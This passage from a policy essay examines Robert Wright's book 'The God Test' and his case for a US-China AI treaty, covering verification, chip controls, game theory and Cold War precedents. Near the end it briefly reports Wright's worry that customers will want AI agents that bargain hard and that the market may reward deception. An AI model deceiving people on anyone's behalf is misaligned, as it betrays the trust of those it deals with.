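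Wright supports the treaty for broader reasons than Harris does. Harris worries most about governments using AI as a cyberweapon, while Wright begins with dangers that cross borders whoever causes them, including terrorists. If a treaty proved impossible to verify, Harris's argument would leave sabotage as the only option. Wright finds sabotage unappealing, partly because it would be hard to keep from escalating into war. By his reasoning, the United States and China would still need each other's help against engineered viruses and criminal hackers.

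Harris's argument is more likely to succeed in Washington because it assumes no goodwill in Beijing. It also depends far more on verification, which Harris calls "very hard".

In his newsletter and his interviews about *The God Test*, Wright doesn't say whether a treaty would cap the size of training runs, ban particular abilities or only delay releases. He also doesn't name an inspector or a penalty for cheating. These choices would determine what the treaty could do. For example, a rule about testing before release would restrain companies, but a government could keep an unreleased model and use it against its rival.

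Wright is aware of the problem. In *The God Test*, a podcast episode with the same title as the book, he told his interviewer, the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith, that government review of new models was a "two-edged sword", and he mentioned reports that the United States was using Mythos in offensive cyber operations. A treaty that addressed Harris's fear would have to limit what governments do with their models, which is much harder for outsiders to see than a product launch.

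Neither country seems close to signing such a treaty. Shortly before the September summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the United States and China weren't ready to slow down but still had plenty to discuss.

### Checking that both sides comply

Wright concedes that AI will be harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which countries can make only in specialised plants, and missiles are large enough for inspectors to count. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah, to check what left the gates. A trained AI model is a computer file that its owner can copy quickly. Inspectors who found the file would still have to work out what it could do, since the same model might tutor schoolchildren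 or write hacking software.

Training the largest models is easier to observe because it takes huge numbers of chips and enormous amounts of electricity. Wright told Goldsmith that a huge training cluster "is not that hard to spot", so a pause in training major new models is probably the easiest measure to verify. He expects that governments will eventually need much finer checks. A ban on giant training runs wouldn't stop someone from modifying an open-weight model on a few machines. As training methods improve, developers can also reach the same ability with fewer chips, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

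Labenz told Wright that some researchers want individual chips, or whole data centres, to report to a central authority whether they are training a model or running a finished one. This would go much further than confirming where chips are, which he believes is already possible. During a pause, a company could keep serving its customers while inspectors confirmed that it wasn't building a successor model. Labenz said the idea still needs serious technical work.

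One difficulty is that training a model overlaps with running it. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model makes many attempts at a task and developers adjust it to favour the successful ones, so a large part of training consists of running the model. The reports would also not cover any chips a government had hidden, and a government might tamper with the chips it had declared.

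Trust in the hardware would also be a problem because American companies design most of the leading chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the largest of these companies, over alleged "backdoors" in a chip it sold there, after American legislators proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. China would be unlikely to accept a reporting device it could not examine. The two countries would probably have to design one together, but American chip controls discourage such cooperation.

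Goldsmith thinks the history of biological weapons shows how little to expect from treaties. He argues that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has failed because the same research can serve medicine or war, much of it takes place in companies and universities, and countries with an advantage are reluctant to give it up. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing it. Goldsmith considers biological weapons one of the easiest of the dangers Wright wants governments to control.

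Wright agrees that the convention is "toothless", since it has no means of enforcement. He thinks the Chemical Weapons Convention is somewhat more promising because it provides penalties. He was also disappointed by the response to COVID-19. He told Goldsmith that the virus may have escaped from a Chinese laboratory, and that people should have concluded that countries need to see more of what happens in one another's laboratories. Instead, he said, most Americans who suspected a leak simply blamed China.

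The United States has also opposed inspections. In 2001 it rejected a draft agreement that would have added them to the biological weapons treaty, arguing that they would put its biodefence work and its companies' secrets at risk. This supports Wright's old complaint that America resists rules that would also bind it. It also suggests how hard it would be to win American support for an AI treaty, because inspectors would need access to some of the country's most valuable commercial secrets.

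### International rules without a world government

Rozenshtein suggested to Wright that *The God Test* in effect argues for a kind of world government. Wright replied that he prefers the term "global governance", partly because it provokes less hostility, but mainly because "world government" suggests more central power. He wants nations to keep a say in the rules, and wants no more global governance than the technology requires. The United States and China could do much of the work together, which he calls international rather than global governance.

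Wright worries about central power because AI is so useful for surveillance and control. He doesn't want an American president to have too much control over it either, but he told Rozenshtein that a totalitarian government of the whole planet would have no foreign rivals left to challenge it. In a passage of *The God Test* quoted by The Cognitive Revolution, he predicts that some kind of "global brain" will form regardless. People can build it gradually and carefully, or they can put it together in a crisis and may then "stumble" into a prison. Wright thus accepts the danger that Fukuyama saw in *Nonzero*, a planetary police state after a catastrophe, and uses it as a reason to start early.

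His wish to spread power widely makes enforcement harder. Under the nuclear non-proliferation system, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants but has no power to punish anyone. It can report a violator to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency on this model would be decentralised enough for Wright, but it couldn't punish either of the two countries that matter most. Each would have to deter the other from cheating by threatening to leave the treaty. That threat worked fairly well for missiles, which took years to build in large numbers, but it would work badly for AI if a secret lead of a few months could be decisive.

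Goldsmith also doubts that an agreement between two countries could grow into one among 190. He told Wright that the Western alliance cooperated during the Cold War because the United States paid for much of it and protected its members, and nobody is offering such terms for AI. International law usually takes decades to build, and Wright himself says the world doesn't have that long. Wright pointed out that in the few months since Mythos appeared, Washington had begun to discuss AI with Beijing, and a new executive order had set up a government review of models before release. Those changes came quickly, but the review is voluntary, and neither step gave another country any power over the United States.

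In June 2026, in *The US-China AI Race*, Wright discussed the case against global AI governance, and whether a global pause is possible, with Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. The American government now also opposes global rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the positions the two presidents took in Shenzhen on the same day they agreed on guardrails. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump objected to global rules because they could constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control.

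After the Beijing summit, Wright named Trump's aversion to international governance as an obstacle to his "dream scenario" and wrote that China under Xi takes a more active part in international institutions. But Xi risks little by supporting cooperation while Washington refuses to negotiate binding rules, and he has not had to decide whether to let foreign inspectors into China's AI laboratories.

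## How shared danger could become trust

If no outside body can punish the United States or China for breaking an AI treaty, each government has to rely on what it expects the other to do. Wright thinks fear of AI can lead each to expect more cooperation from the other. Publishers Weekly (2026) quotes his line in *The God Test* that "shared trepidation" can foster cooperation. Kirkus Reviews (2026) quotes his bolder prediction that the more godlike AI is, "the better we'll get at cooperating to tame its ferocity". However, sharing a fear would not necessarily make the two governments trust each other.

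### What a common danger changes

A simple game, which is not Wright's own, illustrates how fear can affect countries' choices. Two countries each decide whether to race ahead with AI or hold back, and each gets a score, with higher scores better. In the right-hand column, racing endangers both countries, so each loses 2 points if one races and 3 if both do.

| | No shared danger | Shared danger |
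|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | Racer 4, other 0 | Racer 2, other −2 |
| Both race | 2 each | −1 each |

Without the shared danger, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other country holds back, a country scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the other country races, it scores 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both therefore race and score 2, although both would have scored 3 if they had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Fukuyama raised against *Nonzero*.

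Because of the danger, a country that expects its rival to hold back now does better by holding back too, which gets it 3, than by racing, which gets it 2. A country that expects its rival to race should still race, because −1 is better than −2. The game therefore has a good stable outcome, in which both countries hold back, and a bad one, in which both race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) argues that the real competition over AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

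With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. The danger makes that belief a reason to hold back, but doesn't create the belief. In the left-hand column, holding back would not be worthwhile even if the country trusted its rival completely.

The good outcome requires both countries to believe in the danger. If only one does, the other still sees the left-hand column and races, and the worried country, expecting this, races too. Both also race if each is worried but thinks the other isn't, so each government needs to know that the other is afraid. Sheehan (2024) reported in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that AI safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but was still bound up with geopolitical competition. On the American side, Wright told Lichtenberg that he took some hope from the Trump administration's decision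 to review powerful models, an idea it had mocked under Biden.

The example also works only if winning the race isn't worth too much. If the lone racer's prize were 10 instead of 4, it would still have 8 after subtracting the danger, and racing would again be the better choice whatever the other side did. Someone who shares Amodei's belief in a decisive lead might well choose a number like that. Leaders will reach Wright's conclusion only if they think the danger is large compared with the prize.

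Even without a decisive lead, a country may gain more from AI than from nuclear weapons. A June 2026 review of *The God Test* on the blog Finite Ape points out that a nuclear weapon does little for its owner outside a war or a standoff, so two countries that both give it up may be just as well off. But AI brings immediate profits that companies and governments can keep for themselves. Restraint therefore costs more, though a treaty covering only the most dangerous models would still allow much of that profit.

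### Cognitive empathy and the spiral of fear

Wright believes that governments expect the worst of each other partly because of attribution error. He gave 80,000 Hours the example of a customer who is rude to a checkout clerk. An onlooker may decide that the man is a jerk, when he may just have had terrible news about his family. People seldom make such excuses for their enemies, and they also explain away an enemy's good behaviour, for example as showing off. Explaining away good behaviour may do more harm in the stag hunt, because a government that dismisses every concession as a trick will never come to expect restraint.

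Fear can also grow without bias. Wright (2021), in *Tribalism Among Nations*, describes the security dilemma, which he credits to the field of Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the psychology of international relations. A country that strengthens its army for defence also becomes better able to attack. Its neighbour arms in response, also for defence, which gives the first country a reason to arm further. Jervis stressed that this can happen even when both governments see each other's peaceful intentions clearly, since a peaceful government may fall or change its mind. Misperception makes the spiral worse, because each country tends to see the other's defensive moves as aggressive.

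Wright's remedy is cognitive empathy. He wants Americans to get better at predicting what a rival will do, without having to approve of it. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Iran's leaders saw an existential threat when American troops occupied neighboring Iraq, because Washington had just named Iran as part of an "axis of evil" and had earlier backed Iraq in a long war against Iran. Iran's leaders encouraged Iraqi militias to kill American soldiers. Wright doesn't excuse this, but he thinks Washington could have seen the danger coming.

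*The God Test* presents the 1962 Cuban missile crisis as a success story. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Khrushchev took his missiles out of Cuba. Each man had to work out what the other needed to back down. They managed this while their countries remained enemies, so cognitive empathy can come before friendship.

But a sympathetic reading can be wrong. In the same 2021 interview, Wright discussed the Russian troops who had recently gathered near Ukraine. He said he did not applaud the build-up, but that Ukraine had apparently massed troops first, that Russia seemed to be sending a warning, and that its troops had then withdrawn. Russia invaded the following February. Although Wright was talking about the spring build-up, the case shows why a government can't simply adopt the more innocent explanation of a rival's conduct.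 Cognitive empathy is useful if it makes predictions more accurate, including the sometimes alarming ones.

### How chip controls look from each side

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. American supporters describe the policy as defensive. A commentary in Asia Times (2026) argues that Chinese models are worse than American ones mainly because of a shortage of computing power, and that selling China better chips would help it catch up. It argues for keeping the American lead mainly to deter China, which it describes as a threat to Taiwan and Japan.

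Wright told Labenz that many people in China think America simply wants to stay dominant and keep a rising power down. He allows that the American explanation may be entirely right, but argues that Beijing will respond to the motive it perceives.

As an example of how information differs between the two countries, Wright mentioned a story that the United States had bugged a Chinese leader's Boeing, including the bedroom. Labenz had never heard it, and Wright said that everyone in China had. Wright wasn't certain it was true, but newspapers did report in January 2002 that Chinese officials had found more than 20 bugs in President Jiang Zemin's new Boeing 767 after a refit in Texas. A Chinese official who remembers that report will find it easier to believe that an American chip might contain a backdoor.

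Wright also thinks the controls backfire. In *America's Self-Defeating Chip War on China*, Wright (2025) said that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that had just shaken the American stock market, exposed a fundamental flaw in the policy. Companies that can't buy enough chips have a strong reason to use them more efficiently, and Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* accepts that DeepSeek's advances may have come about this way. But a company that has learned to use chips efficiently could still do more if it had more of them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

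Other evidence suggests that the controls have slowed China. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the policy analyst Chris McGuire sees signs that they are working and argues that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, can't catch up with Nvidia. A Brookings analysis warned that strict controls might fail while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. But it played down the security risk of selling chips partly because AI progress seemed to have levelled off, and the models of 2026 have proved that wrong.

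Wright's greater fear is that the controls could lead to war over Taiwan. As Lawfare explains, Taiwan makes virtually all of the most advanced chips, and many people have thought this "silicon shield" protects the island, since an invasion would disrupt a supply that China needs. If China can't buy those chips anyway, it has less to lose by attacking. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip industry, and an invasion would do China enormous harm in other ways. Nobody has shown how much the controls affect Beijing's willingness to invade. Wright's complaint that Washington has hardly discussed the question is easier to defend than his warning of war.

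In *The China Chip Rorschach Test* (NonZero Newsletter, December 2025), Wright suggested telling China that the United States would relax its chip export controls to the extent that China helped build a framework for international cooperation on AI. He wanted to use American leverage while it lasted "to move the world to a place where it's not needed". Trump had just agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee. Under Wright's deal, the United States would have asked for help with AI safety as well as, or instead of, money.

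The offer makes sense only if the controls hurt China, since Beijing would concede nothing to end a policy that didn't work. This conflicts somewhat with Wright's view that the controls are self-defeating, though he could say that they work now and will work less well as China learns to make its own chips. Chinese officials who think America wants to hold China back might also see the offer as blackmail, and they would know the next president could bring the controls back. Wright would probably need to propose something harder to reverse.

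Many AI safety advocates dislike any such trade. In the same newsletter, Wright quotes the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who said that Trump's policy would give away much of America's AI edge for "30 pieces of silver". Wright objects that a country can't carefully control the pace of a dangerous technology while relying on its rapid advance to stay dominant. He also says that when he asks supporters of tough controls how America should eventually use its lead, their answers become "fuzzy". This criticism is unfair to Amodei, who wants to use some of the lead for safety and the rest to attract other countries into a coalition.

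### Organic transparency

A government that understands its rival's motives still needs to know what the rival is doing. Wright expects formal inspections to miss a lot, so he wants to add the organic transparency that comes from ordinary contact. He told Labenz that when Chinese and American business people have drinks together, or scientists and performers visit each other's countries, each side learns more about the other. During the Cold War, he said, Americans were fairly sure that Britain and France were not planning anything against them, partly because so many people travelled and did business between the countries that Americans would have known if they were.

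The comparison with allies is weaker evidence than Wright suggests, because the openness of Britain and France was a result of their friendship with the United States as well as a cause of it. Both countries had the same enemy as the United States and depended on its protection, so they had little reason to plot against it.

The history of biological weapons offers a better example. In 1989 an ordinary business trip to France gave Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a laboratory in the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, the chance to defect to Britain. He revealed far more about the programme than anyone had learned through the treaty banning such weapons.

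COVID-19 is a less encouraging case. American scientists worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology for years before the pandemic, and the American government funded some research there. Outsiders still can't establish whether the virus came from that laboratory. The Chinese government restricted access to records and samples, and the scientists' earlier ties could not make up for the missing evidence. Informal contact may give an early hint that something is wrong, but a government can usually hide the details if it is determined to.

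Openness also helps spies. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, with stealing files about its AI chips and data centres while secretly working with companies in China. The country with the better technology has more to lose from openness. Wright conceded to Labenz that economic engagement can have "downside byproducts", especially if it happens too fast. Losing some American secrets might trouble him less than it would trouble Amodei, because he wants neither country to dominate AI. But he would have to persuade American companies and voters to accept such losses.

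The recent past is also discouraging. Trade in goods between the United States and China reached a record of about $690 billion in 2022, the same year Washington imposed sweeping chip controls. Decades of trade, study and travel had not prevented the rivalry, and cheap Chinese imports had helped turn many Americans against China by putting some of them out of work. Engagement may have kept relations from getting even worse, but Wright's argument requires it to improve them.

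### Narrow deals or a broader détente

In August 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, published an article in *Foreign Affairs* on governing AI. They argued that because AI spreads so easily, rules for it must have no gaps, and a single defector could undo them. They hoped that Washington and Beijing could create "areas of commonality" on AI while remaining rivals elsewhere. They also suggested that the two countries might work together to stop the spread of dangerous AI with "interventionist cybertools", which Wright thought could mean deciding jointly when to break into another nation's computers.

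In NonZero Newsletter's *AI enlightenment is dawning*, Wright welcomed the article but thought its conclusion did not go far enough given its premises. He suggested that if AI was that dangerous and that hard to regulate, cooperation on it was far more important than everything that divided the two countries. He wanted both governments to give lower priority to the foreign policy goals that caused the tension, which would also make intrusive monitoring easier for them to accept.

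The argument explains why a broad détente would be desirable, but not how to get one. Even if both governments ranked AI above Taiwan, they would still have to decide what to do about Taiwan. And if one country cared more about reaching an agreement, the other could demand bigger concessions. The two governments could start on Bremmer and Suleyman's smaller zone of cooperation, by contrast, without first settling their other quarrels.

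People who argue for narrow deals usually cite the Cold War. In May 1972 Richard Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships were using. Later that month Leonid Brezhnev received him in Moscow anyway, and they signed the first agreements limiting nuclear missiles. In his interview with Rozenshtein, Wright accepted that a tense relationship doesn't have to rule out such deals, though he still doubts they will be enough for AI.

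The Cold War agreements give Wright some support. The United States and the Soviet Union checked the 1972 limits mainly with satellites, so neither had to let the other's inspectors in. The INF Treaty's much closer inspections came only when Gorbachev was already opening up the Soviet Union. AI needs closer inspection than missiles, which suggests that an AI agreement may also need a thaw in relations.

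But intrusive inspections can continue after relations worsen. Under New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, American and Russian inspectors kept visiting each other's bases for six years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. This record suggests that better relations matter most when governments first agree to inspections, and that a serious enough conflict can still end them. It doesn't support waiting for a broad improvement in relations before making smaller deals, and Wright himself hopes that the present talks will grow.

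### Whether minds can change in time

Wiblin's objection that changing people's habits of mind is a "heavy lift" is stronger now than it was in 2021, because Wright now thinks there is much less time. Wright's expected-value reply is a reason to try, but it equally supports any other plan with a small chance of success, including Wiblin's technical defences. To justify preferring his own plan, Wright would have to show that it is more likely to succeed for the same effort.

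Wiblin suggested the narrower goal of teaching mindfulness to the American foreign-policy elite. Wright advocates meditation but said he wouldn't want the world's fate to depend on converting its leaders to it. He added that people can use mindfulness for bad purposes, and he was more interested in programmes that teach cognitive empathy, which also makes people better negotiators. The stag hunt supports focusing on this elite, since only the people who decide policy need to expect restraint from the other country. American voters still matter, because a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and Wright thinks politicians and arms makers often gain by exaggerating threats.

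Several reviewers of *The God Test* doubted that Wright had faced these difficulties. Publishers Weekly called his solutions "overly simplistic". Finite Ape's reviewer, who has followed Wright for about 15 years, found the policy too vague and complained that Wright never asks whether any of it could happen. Kirkus Reviews called the book a compelling case for improving AI by changing ourselves, but its review didn't examine how governments would reach an agreement.

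Other reviewers agreed with Wright's goal but doubted that people would pursue it. Scialabba (2026) called the case for some international governance of AI a "no-brainer", then observed that nuclear disarmament and strict control of greenhouse gases had been no-brainers for decades. In The New Republic, Jacob Bacharach, who is sympathetic to global governance, wrote that more than 80 years of nuclear danger had made humanity "neither wiser nor more cooperative".

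Bacharach goes too far, because fear of nuclear war did help to produce cooperation. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, largely because Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their arsenals. But the fear didn't produce lasting trust, and the cuts came four decades after Hiroshima, which is longer than Wright expects to have for AI.

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor compares Wright's hope to a Dr. Seuss story in which political leaders' hearts grow three sizes just in time. He would normally dismiss it, but he thinks an outside threat can end tribal fights. He also hopes AI companies will keep training their models to talk to users in ways that reduce polarisation. Wright is less confident about the companies. He told Labenz that customers will want AIs that represent them selectively and bargain hard for them, so the market may reward deception.

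Past cooperation often followed a scare. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and signed the partial test ban in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. Wright told Lichtenberg that catastrophes lead people to think ambitiously about restructuring the world, and that he hoped it wouldn't take one this time. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos may have served as a milder warning. Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI a month later.
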